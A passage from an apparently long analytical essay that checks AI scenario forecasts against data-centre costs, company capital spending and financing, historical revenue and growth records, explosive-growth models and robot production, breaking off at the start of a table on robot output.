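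The largest sites have not grown more slowly either. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months before the argument appeared, and their power use doubled every year. Since 2024, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months in computing power and every ten months in electrical power. This evidence is indirect, because Epoch AI's argument was about a company's total computing power, and a company can make its largest site grow faster than that total by concentrating its chips there. But OpenAI's forecast of its power capacity in 2027 also implies growth of at least 2.3-fold a year.

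Most of the sites that would properly test the argument are unfinished. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects that the record will fall behind its trend for a while and catch up in late 2027 or early 2028, when two very large sites should open. If those sites are delayed by a year or more, or if investors stop funding new sites until they see returns, the slowdown Epoch AI predicted may have arrived late. Chip factories are a harder problem for the industry because they have the longest lead times in Epoch AI's table and AI companies don't build them.

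## Capital spending: what company accounts and financing data show

An auditor can calculate the annual cost of a scenario's data centres by multiplying the gigawatts added each year by the cost per gigawatt. Company accounts help show whether anyone is spending that much and whether customers pay enough to sustain the spending.

### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates of the cost per gigawatt of data-centre capacity range from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because analysts define that gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's $30 billion is for each gigawatt that the whole site can draw. The cost for each gigawatt that reaches the servers is $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

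The investment research firm Bernstein has changed its estimate of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity twice in about a year. In autumn 2025 it estimated about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's estimate at the time was $50 to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought was based on later, more expensive chips. In June 2026 Bernstein raised its own figure to $47.3 billion for a site filled with Nvidia's new Rubin chips, 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October it had lowered its estimate to $39.5 billion for Rubin and $34.6 billion for a chip that OpenAI designed, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

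Much of this change comes from memory. The June estimate was based on high-bandwidth memory rising from about $17 a gigabyte to $53 by 2027. In October Bernstein revised its assumptions about memory and storage, lowering its estimated price for a rack (a cabinet of 72 Rubin chips) from $9.1 million to $7.52 million. At June's 3,557 racks per gigawatt, the racks would now cost about $26.7 billion, leaving $12.8 billion for the building, power equipment and cooling. Computing hardware is about two-thirds of the total, as in Epoch AI's estimate. A range of $35 to $40 billion per gigawatt seems reasonable for 2027, though another jump in memory prices could add several billion.

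### What the scenarios would cost

At current prices, the $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027 in Dean's table are probably too little for the hardware it lists. Matching the table's 2027 output would take 10 million Rubin GPUs, in 139,000 racks costing $1.04 trillion. The racks would need 39 gigawatts of data centres, and the buildings would add $500 billion, bringing the total to about $1.5 trillion.

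Better chips could close much of this gap. According to Bernstein, a Rubin rack has 3.5 times the 8-bit performance of the previous generation, whereas Dean assumed a gain of 2.4 times per chip. If the full 3.5-fold gain applied, the scenario would need fewer racks and the cost would fall to about $1.1 trillion.

The same method, using Bernstein's 2025 prices for the previous generation, gives about $810 billion for 2026 instead of $600 billion. The true cost is probably lower, because Google and Amazon pay less for chips they design themselves.

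*Situational Awareness* projected total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Its largest training cluster in 2030 uses 100 gigawatts, contains 100 million H100-equivalents and costs more than $1 trillion. That price fits the number of chips but not the amount of electricity. At current prices, 100 gigawatts would cost $3.5 to $4 trillion. If chip efficiency follows Dean's trend, the chips would need about 27 gigawatts in 2030, or 48 using Epoch AI's figures, and cost between $1 trillion and $1.9 trillion.

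Europe 2031 forecasts capacity in gigawatts, which an auditor can convert to dollars in the same way. It implies that the world adds about 36 gigawatts in 2026, at a cost of $1.3 to $1.4 trillion, and about 75 gigawatts in 2031, at a cost of $2.6 to $3 trillion.

### What companies have spent

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on long-lived assets in 2025. In April, the IEA expected this spending to rise by about 75% in 2026, to somewhat over $700 billion, and third-quarter accounts are in line with that forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their nine-month total to $515 billion, and they expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year.

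The four-company total and Dean's $600 billion measure different things. The total includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and some of that went on ordinary servers. But the total leaves out Oracle, xAI, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and all of China. Since these errors work in opposite directions, world spending on AI data centres in 2026 is probably above Dean's $600 billion and Aschenbrenner's $500 billion.

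The spending that Europe 2031 implies is harder to reconcile with company accounts, because other buyers would have to spend almost as much as the four largest companies combined. It seems more likely that many of the chips counted in the 36 gigawatts don't yet have a data centre to house them, or that the conversion from chips to gigawatts gives too many gigawatts per chip.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in total. That would match Dean's figure for 2027, though it might buy only two-thirds of the hardware. Supply delays can also limit spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

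### How much revenue a data centre needs

Investors want their money back with a return, and they want it before the equipment wears out. The standard formula for the yearly amount is

A = I × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where I is the sum invested, r the yearly return and n the number of years the equipment lasts. A payment t years from now is worth its amount divided by (1 + r)^t today, and the formula finds the equal payments whose values today add up to I. At 10% over five years the multiplier is 0.264, so $1 trillion of spending needs $264 billion a year. Electricity, staff and any profit beyond the 10% come on top.

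This table gives the yearly charge on $1 trillion, in billions of dollars.

| Years of use | 6% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 374 | 402 | 438 |
| 4 | 289 | 315 | 350 |
| 5 | 237 | 264 | 298 |
| 6 | 203 | 230 | 264 |
| 7 | 179 | 205 | 240 |

The life of the chips matters more than the return. Cutting the chips' life from five years to three adds $138 billion a year at a 10% return, while raising the return from 10% to 15% adds $34 billion.

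Buildings last much longer than chips, so the $264 billion charge is too high for whole data centres. If two-thirds of the $1 trillion is spent on hardware that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last twenty, the charge falls to about $215 billion.

Epoch AI applied the same formula to a typical US site with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Including electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes, the site costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity is a small part of the total. It comes to about $0.6 billion a year under Epoch AI's assumptions about price and use, and $1.3 billion under Bernstein's, which assume nearly twice the price and full use.

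Company profits also depend on how long companies assume their chips will last. Google's parent, Alphabet, generally spreads the cost of servers over six years, so it records a sixth of the cost each year. If the servers were worth replacing after four years, the yearly cost would be 50% higher than the accounts show.

Charges accumulate because each year's revenue also has to cover chips bought in earlier years. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Adding their spending for 2025 and 2026 brings the total to about $1.4 trillion, which would take roughly $300 billion a year in revenue to cover. Another $1 trillion of spending in 2027 would raise the revenue needed to more than $500 billion a year.

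### Counting each dollar once

The most direct comparison is with the revenue of companies that sell AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four such quarters would total $68 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November.

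These two figures are calculated differently. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that the company's annualised figure combines current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use. Anthropic also counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes. In September OpenAI was using a figure of $70 billion, which Axios later reported included partner sales in full.

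The larger figure is the better measure of whether customers can support the data centres, because partners such as Microsoft also own data centres and their share of sales helps pay for them. By that measure, customers of the two companies pay about $140 billion a year.

Adding the cloud companies' revenue from AI developers to the developers' own revenue would count some customer spending twice. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing, and Amazon pays Nvidia $40 for chips. The three companies report $200 of revenue, but only the bank's $100 comes from an end customer. Amazon's sales to Anthropic are real revenue for Amazon, but they aren't further evidence of demand for AI.

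Spending commitments overlap in the same way. When Anthropic promises to rent a data centre from a cloud company, and that company promises to buy the chips for it, the same data centre appears in both companies' commitments. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Five large technology companies together have promised more than $3 trillion, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026).

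The $140 billion from the two AI companies' customers falls short of the roughly $300 billion that the spending requires, and some of it must go to paying staff. Other income fills part of the gap. Businesses rent AI chips from cloud companies, and Google and Meta use AI to choose what to show people and to sell advertising. Dean estimated in 2025 that Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI computing to develop more general AI. The rest mostly ran their recommendation systems, whose earnings appear in the accounts as advertising. Neither company reports how much of its advertising income depends on the new hardware, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

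### Who could pay for the next trillion

So far, the four largest companies have funded their capital spending mostly with cash from their own operations. In the year to September they had about $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's quarterly growth rates suggest they spent roughly $640 billion in that year, which implies that their operations produced about $700 billion. Capital spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would exceed that by about $300 billion. If cash from operations grew by 20%, they would still need about $160 billion from elsewhere, before paying dividends. Amazon, Google and Meta already spent more than they took in during the third quarter.

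Companies with such high profits should be able to borrow enough to cover the $160 billion shortfall. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in a single offering in October 2025, and US companies with good credit ratings sell well over $1 trillion of bonds in a normal year. Another $160 billion would still be a large addition to this market.

Companies can also rent data centres instead of owning them outright. Meta holds a 20% share of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent from 2028 and 2029. Its partners, which include funds run by the private lender Blue Owl, provide the other $33 billion or so. An auditor who adds up only capital spending will miss that $33 billion, while one who adds both the construction cost and the later rent will count it twice.

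AI developers depend much more on outside investors. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. That would pay for only about two gigawatts of data-centre capacity, though Anthropic already had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI has $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion this year, so it could continue at that rate for almost three years. But it has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and its asking price.

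Suppliers can fill some of the gap. Nvidia's $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus would cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the first 4.25 gigawatts. This can make sense for Nvidia, which earns a large profit on each chip. However, if OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise even if AI has gained no new customers. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost heavily when many of them failed.

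Financing probably doesn't rule out the trillion dollars of spending in AI 2027. The $2 trillion that *Situational Awareness* projects for 2028 is much more doubtful, because the largest companies would need to double their cash flow in two years, or investors would have to provide something like a trillion dollars in a single year. The $8 trillion it projects for 2030 equals about a quarter of current annual US output. No plausible combination of present cash flow and borrowing could pay for that, so the scenario depends on AI having made the economy much richer by then.

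### Railways and telecoms

Past investment booms give some idea of how much a country can put into one technology. Economic historians estimate that British railway investment was about 7% of national output in 1847. US telecom companies spent about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of output.

| Spending in one year | Share of national output |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% |
| US telecoms, 2000 | about 1.2% |
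| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | about 2.3% of US output |
| AI 2027's world total for 2027 | about 3% of US output |

The shares for AI are somewhat too high, because part of the money goes to data centres outside the United States and part isn't for AI. Even so, the present boom is larger than the telecom boom and much smaller than the railway mania, so spending a trillion dollars a year is within the historical range.

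But railways lasted for decades. If track lasts forty years, investors who want a 10% return need about 10 cents a year for every dollar they spent, compared with 21 to 26 cents for a data centre. At those rates, investors needed yearly payments of about 0.7% of national output on Britain's 1847 railway spending, close to the 0.5 to 0.6% needed on the four companies' 2026 spending.

The difference in lifetimes also matters if demand arrives late. Many telecom investors lost their money after 2000, but later owners used the fibre-optic cable already in the ground. A chip, by contrast, loses most of its value if it stands idle for four years.

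The US telecom and British railway booms both ended while their technologies were still useful. US telecom spending fell by about half in three years. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising for another two years because companies had already started the lines. Record capital spending in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that investors are still confident, since much of it follows from decisions made a year or more earlier.

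### Is revenue catching up?

One reading of the accounts is that revenue is catching up with the spending. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, so its customers already cover its current computing costs, including training. Its official operating loss was $567 million, which it attributed mainly to computing bought at short notice at much higher prices. On this reading, it paid those prices because it had more demand than it could serve. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also fell from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter.

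The build-out may instead depend on investors continuing to believe in revenue that hasn't arrived. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November and was about 20% below the company's target. The day after that report, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8%, although Nvidia's chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing. Paying its $895 billion evenly over ten years would cost Anthropic about $90 billion a year, more than its current annualised revenue. The IEA also thinks data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own resources, which makes growth sensitive to market sentiment.

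Anthropic's results mostly fit the first reading and OpenAI's recent ones the second. For the industry as a whole, it is useful to compare new revenue with new charges. Anthropic and OpenAI together added about $87 billion of yearly revenue over the past year, based on multiplying third-quarter revenue by four. The four large companies' spending in 2026 adds about $157 billion a year in charges. The two AI companies' new revenue equals a little over half of those charges, before counting revenue from cloud customers and advertising. If that proportion rises through 2027, even as another trillion dollars of spending adds $215 billion to the yearly charge, revenue is catching up. If it falls for several quarters, investors are covering a growing share of the cost.

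Rental prices for older chips would help show how large those charges really are. If companies in 2027 still pay well to rent H100s bought in 2023, a useful life of five or six years is realistic. If rents fall close to the cost of electricity, owners need to recover their money in three or four years, and the annual charge on each new trillion dollars of spending rises by tens of billions of dollars or more.

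The price of computing at short notice is another good indicator, because it should fall soon after supply overtakes demand. Cuts in spending plans are harder to interpret. Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion because of late deliveries, whereas a company that cancelled chip orders while its finished buildings stood empty would be reacting to weak demand.

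## Revenue and economic growth: what the historical record allows

The data centres in these scenarios pay for themselves only if AI revenue keeps growing very fast, and in the later chapters the whole economy usually speeds up as well. To judge such claims, an auditor converts each one into a yearly growth rate and compares it with the fastest on record. If an amount grows from S to E in n years, it multiplies each year by an average of

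g = (E ÷ S)^(1/n)

Dean has the leading company's revenue growing from $1 billion in 2023 to $140 billion in 2027, or 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's own figures imply slower growth. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027. That would require 2.8-fold growth a year from about $13 billion in 2025. OpenAI later projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Fortune, 2026), which would require about 1.85-fold growth a year from the same 2025 base.

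### The fastest growth on record

Large companies and economies usually grow more slowly than small ones, so a fair comparison uses companies or economies of similar size. Most of the company figures below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Its list of companies came partly from asking chatbots and was then checked by hand, so it may omit a faster case. The closest figure for an industry is the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make up most of the market for the most advanced AI. That figure comes from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The figures for China come from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

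| | Record | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, from under $1 billion | Moderna, 2021 | more than tenfold in a year | Epoch AI |
| Company, from over $10 billion | Gilead, 2014 | 2.3-fold in a year | Epoch AI |
| Company, $10 billion to $100 billion | ByteDance, 2019 to 2024 | 1.6-fold a year | Epoch AI |
| Industry | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | 4.7-fold in a year | You and Bye |
| Large country, one year | China, 1984 | about 15% | Erdil and Besiroglu |
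| Large country, sustained | China, about 1980 to 2010 | about 10% a year | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Small country, one year | Guyana, 2022 | over 60% | World Bank |
| World, sustained | 1950 to 1973 | about 5% a year | Angus Maddison, economic historian |

Most of the company records before 2025 had unusual causes. Moderna sold a vaccine in a pandemic, and Gilead had a new cure for hepatitis C. Gilead's revenue then levelled off and fell. Guyana is the only economy in the table that has grown faster than the 50% in AI 2040, and it is a country of 800,000 people that had begun pumping oil from a large new offshore field. By comparison, US output grew about 5% a year during the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

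### From $1 billion to $100 billion

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of AI 2027, studied how long the largest technology companies took to reach $100 billion in revenue. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, gave the times in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*. Microsoft took 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 6.

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* measures the 14-year record to reach $100 billion in revenue from a start at zero, while Dean's summary of the study measures it from $1 billion. Dean's version is probably right, because Google started in 1998 and took 19 years to pass $100 billion in 2017, so the 14 years must begin later.

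FutureSearch found that the record time falls by about 40% per decade. If ByteDance passed its first billion around 2017 and OpenAI did so in 2023, six years of that trend would cut the record from 6 years to 6 × 0.6^0.6, or about 4.4. The leading company in AI 2027 takes about four years, which would be a record but only slightly faster than the trend.

The trend is based on five companies, which FutureSearch could include only because they succeeded. It gives some indication of how fast the next successful company might grow, but very little of whether a particular company will succeed. Inflation and economic growth also make $100 billion easier to reach each decade. Schwarz himself was doubtful and thought a four-year path would require something close to a monopoly. FutureSearch's revised median forecast for OpenAI's revenue in 2027 was $41 billion.

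According to the study, for OpenAI's total revenue to approach $100 billion by mid-2027, its revenue from agents (AI systems that carry out whole tasks with little supervision) would have to rise from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion. That is a 125-fold increase in about two and a half years, or roughly sevenfold a year, while consumer revenue would rise less than fourfold over the whole period. A company's overall growth rate can therefore look acceptable even when it depends on one product growing much faster.

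### What AI companies did next

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first seven or eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

Annualised figures overstate a fast-growing company's yearly revenue, so the fair comparison with ByteDance uses calendar years. Anthropic's revenue first exceeded $1 billion in calendar year 2025. Based on its quarterly accounts, revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the full year should exceed $50 billion unless sales fall. If revenue then doubles in 2027, Anthropic will have reached $100 billion two years after its first year above $1 billion, compared with six years for ByteDance.

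Anthropic took part of this growth from OpenAI, and it counts sales through cloud partners in full. Its growth has also slowed. The third-quarter increase of 47% would compound to 4.7-fold over a year, compared with 35-fold for the previous quarter's 144%. But even 4.7-fold is twice the best annual growth that Epoch AI found for any company already above $10 billion in revenue. An auditor who had treated the earlier record as a limit in 2025 would have rejected growth that then happened.

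The AI Futures Project has tried to relate revenue to capability instead of to time. It found that the leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. An auditor can use this to check whether a scenario's revenue and capability claims are consistent. If the best model gains 30 points, revenue should rise about a hundredfold, and a writer who projects only a tenfold rise needs to give a reason. The relationship is rough, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

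### A collision with the world economy

The best models gain about 15 points a year, so the relationship implies tenfold yearly growth, which is also roughly Anthropic's average over several years. The AI Futures Project expects it to slow to between five- and sevenfold. Neither rate can last long. If R is current revenue and W the size of the world economy, revenue growing g-fold a year reaches W after

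T = ln(W ÷ R) ÷ ln(g) years

Anthropic's third quarter multiplied by four gives R = $68 billion, and Epoch AI puts W at roughly $110 trillion.

| Yearly growth | Years to reach $110 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.2 | late 2029 |
| 5.5-fold | 4.3 | end of 2030 |
| 4.7-fold (latest quarter's pace) | 4.8 | mid-2031 |
| 3-fold | 6.7 | spring 2033 |

A similar calculation by You and Bye for OpenAI and Anthropic combined gave about six years at threefold growth, though they warned against treating it as a forecast.

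The date when revenue would reach the ceiling, W, depends little on where the ceiling is set. Doubling or halving W moves the date by less than four months if revenue grows tenfold a year, and by about five months if it grows 5.5-fold. It therefore matters little that revenue isn't strictly comparable with GDP, which counts only the value each company adds. If AI made the whole world economy grow by 30% a year, revenue would catch up about five months later at tenfold growth and nine or ten months later at 5.5-fold.

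This calculation shows that growth has to slow within a few years, but it gives almost no information about when. If growth fell to twofold a year now, Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion in just under four years. If growth stayed at tenfold for two more years and then stopped, revenue would level off at $6.8 trillion. The calculation allows both paths, though they describe very different worlds. A critic can therefore use it against a scenario that extends tenfold growth to 2030, but not against one that extends it to 2027.

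### Whose income buys the output?

AI revenue depends on customers having enough income to pay for it, and this limit applies long before that revenue equals the world economy. It was the main issue in the dispute over CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a February 2026 story that its writers call a scenario, not a prediction. In the story, written as a memo from June 2028, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers stop spending, US unemployment reaches 10.2% and the stock market falls 38%. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the story's term "Ghost GDP" as output that benefits the owners of computing but never circulates among consumers.

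Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, objected that the story breaks an accounting identity. All measured output is also somebody's spending:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If output rises while consumption falls, another component of total demand must rise. A scenario in which output surges while total demand collapses is therefore inconsistent.

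Taken literally, "Ghost GDP" is impossible, because somebody bought everything counted in GDP. But most of the scenario can still happen if its events come in the right order. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* summarises it as having a recession that starts in the second quarter of 2027. If the boom comes before the recession and the slump after, output and demand rise together and then fall together, so they stay equal throughout.

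As a rough example, suppose AI moves 10% of US output from wages to profits. If workers would have spent 95% of that money and owners spend 40% of it on consumption, consumption falls by 5.5% of output. Citadel Securities puts AI capital spending at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, so the fall is about $1.8 trillion a year. To fill that gap alone, AI investment would have to rise to about $2.4 trillion. During the boom, companies in the story spend their savings on AI investment. The slump happens only if they stop and nobody else replaces that spending.

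In *On that AI “doom loop”*, Shearing (2026) concedes that the slump could happen if a few technology companies earned most of the gains and saved them, but thinks CitriniResearch overlooked the people who would benefit from AI. If AI ruins travel agencies, their former customers can spend the money elsewhere. Governments could also tax the extra profits and spend the proceeds, as they spent heavily during the pandemic. These are good reasons to think the slump unlikely, but they depend on how people and governments would behave, which we can't settle with arithmetic.

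History offers some support for the first half of the story. As Lichtenberg recounts, British output per person rose in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause.

Citadel Securities also argued that replacing office workers would take "orders of magnitude" more computing, which would become too expensive, but gave no numbers. A rise in unemployment from 4.3% to 10.2% means about 10 million more people out of work. Erdil and Besiroglu use a common estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of an H100. At 40% of top speed, 2.5 H100s match one brain, but they can run all week while a person works 40 hours. Replacing 10 million workers would therefore take only about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of what manufacturers had sold by the end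 of 2025. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, it would take about 60 million, more than will probably exist at the end of 2026. The objection would be stronger against a scenario in which AI replaces all office workers.

### Could the whole economy grow by 30% a year?

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, so that a recovery from a crash doesn't count. They give three arguments that AI could cause such growth.

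The most general argument for accelerating growth is that AI could let investment increase the supply of labour. In this model, output is Y = A × K^β, where A is technology and K is everything that investment can increase. Today K excludes labour, because reinvesting profits doesn't produce more people. If AI can do people's work, K includes labour too. More output then pays for more AI workers and more research, which raise output again. Growth keeps accelerating if β + λ/φ is greater than 1, where λ/φ measures how much research improves technology as ideas get harder to find. Existing estimates put λ/φ at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. Doubling every worker, machine and building should roughly double output, which would make β about 1.

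Their second argument requires only that AI workers be cheap enough for their number to grow by 30% a year, with no new technology. The third estimates a one-time increase in output. If AI takes over all but a fraction f of tasks, and does them in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ describes how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. With a pessimistic ρ of −2, automating 90% of tasks raises output 32-fold, or about 41% a year if spread over ten years.

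They also examined nine objections and estimated how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Chance of preventing it | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10 to 33% each | regulation; shortages of inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; AI that doesn't reliably do what people want; growth that statistics fail to capture |
| 1 to 10% each | research harder than expected; customers who prefer human work; the record of past technologies; the laws of physics |

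If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chance is higher because AI able to overcome one obstacle could probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) projects a much slower path. It treats tasks as weak links, so the slowest task limits total output however fast the others improve. It uses about 70 years of US data, in which machines' productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. If companies had automated nothing new after 1950, nearly all the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

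In the model's projections, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. This holds even in a version that ends in explosive growth, because the explosion comes so late. The paper is an early draft, and the authors warn that its numbers will change, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines already do.

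Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument also includes weak links, so their main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is over how soon the last tasks could be automated. With ρ at −2, automating half of all tasks raises output less than threefold, automating 90% raises it 32-fold, and automating 95% raises it 89-fold, so most of the gain comes from the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect those tasks to take a long time to automate because they base the pace of automation on the past, while Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could automate them in a few decades at most. A scenario with 30% growth therefore needs an account of how the last tasks get automated, including the physical ones.

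Economists' forecasts span this whole range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. The highest comes from a model by Erdil and others at Epoch AI, though Erdil doesn't personally expect the United States to average 30% over the next ten years. Growth on that scale has not begun. In mid-2026, BMO Economics forecast US growth of 1.9% for the third quarter.

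### The price of a manufactured worker

Past growth records all come from economies that could not manufacture workers. China grew at 10% a year largely by moving farm workers into factories and adopting technology from abroad, but past births still limited the size of its workforce. If companies could build AI workers, the birth rate would no longer limit growth, and past records would be a poor guide to how fast an economy could grow.

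That makes the cost of an AI worker one of the most important numbers in the debate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of an AI that does one person's work and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From the price of an H100 and the brain estimate above, they get a cost of $15,000, which requires a saving rate of 20%. Many Western countries have managed that. The other rows of this table apply the same formula to different costs.

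| | Cost per worker | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | $15,000 | 20% |
| With Dean's speed for an H100 | $60,000 | 53% |
| The same, at a 60% lower price | $24,000 | 28% |
| With ten times the brain's computing | $150,000 | 100% |
| With a $100,000 robot for each worker | $115,000 | 83% |

The second row differs because Erdil and Besiroglu credit an H100 with four times the 16-bit speed that Dean does. Cheaper hardware has since made up most of the difference, as Dean's price per H100-equivalent falls by 60% between 2023 and 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu's robot price is for an industrial welding robot, which can't do most physical jobs. They also ignore wear. If AI workers and machines lost 30% of their value each year, the saving rate would have to double.

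The equipment these workers would use is a bigger problem. If companies split their investment evenly between AI workers and everything else, each $15,000 worker would have about $15,000 worth of buildings, machines and vehicles. Today's American worker has about $420,000 worth, by Erdil and Besiroglu's own figures. Their formula allows this gap because it assumes extra labour can replace missing equipment almost without limit. That may be reasonable for writing software, but not for haulage, where extra drivers add little without extra lorries.

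If each worker needed as much equipment as now, 30% growth would require $21 trillion of new capital in the first year, about three-quarters of US GDP in 2023. China's investment peaked at less than half of its output. Explosive growth therefore requires either AI workers that need far less equipment than people do, or factories and machines that become much cheaper and faster to build.

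## Robots and factories: what production studies allow

In the later stages of many AI scenarios, robots build the factories and machines needed by an economy that is growing explosively. How fast that could happen depends on how quickly factories can make robots and more factories.

Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, begins with AI directing human workers, which raises physical output tenfold. Each worker becomes about twice as productive, each firm becomes about three times as productive, and office staff who move to manual work double the manual workforce. Robots then replace these workers. The number of robots doubles in about a year at first, and very small machines could eventually copy themselves in weeks or days.

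### Where the one-year doubling comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The text says billions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much equipment as they own. Davidson and Hadshar think AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less.

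The second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. But the robots would need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

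They call the work a rough research note, and its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" per doubling in the real world, which is slower than the estimate in the main text. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years.

Growth speeds up later because manufacturers learn to make robots at lower cost. In most industries, costs halve after one to five doublings of production, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve every three doublings. 100,000 robots would become 26 billion after 18 doublings, which would take just under six years, and their number would then be doubling in less than a week. If the first doubling took three years, the same growth would take almost 18 years. The timeline therefore depends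 heavily on the starting speed, which is the part of the claim that production data can test.

### What factories make now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates current robot output and how fast it has grown since 2022.

| | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
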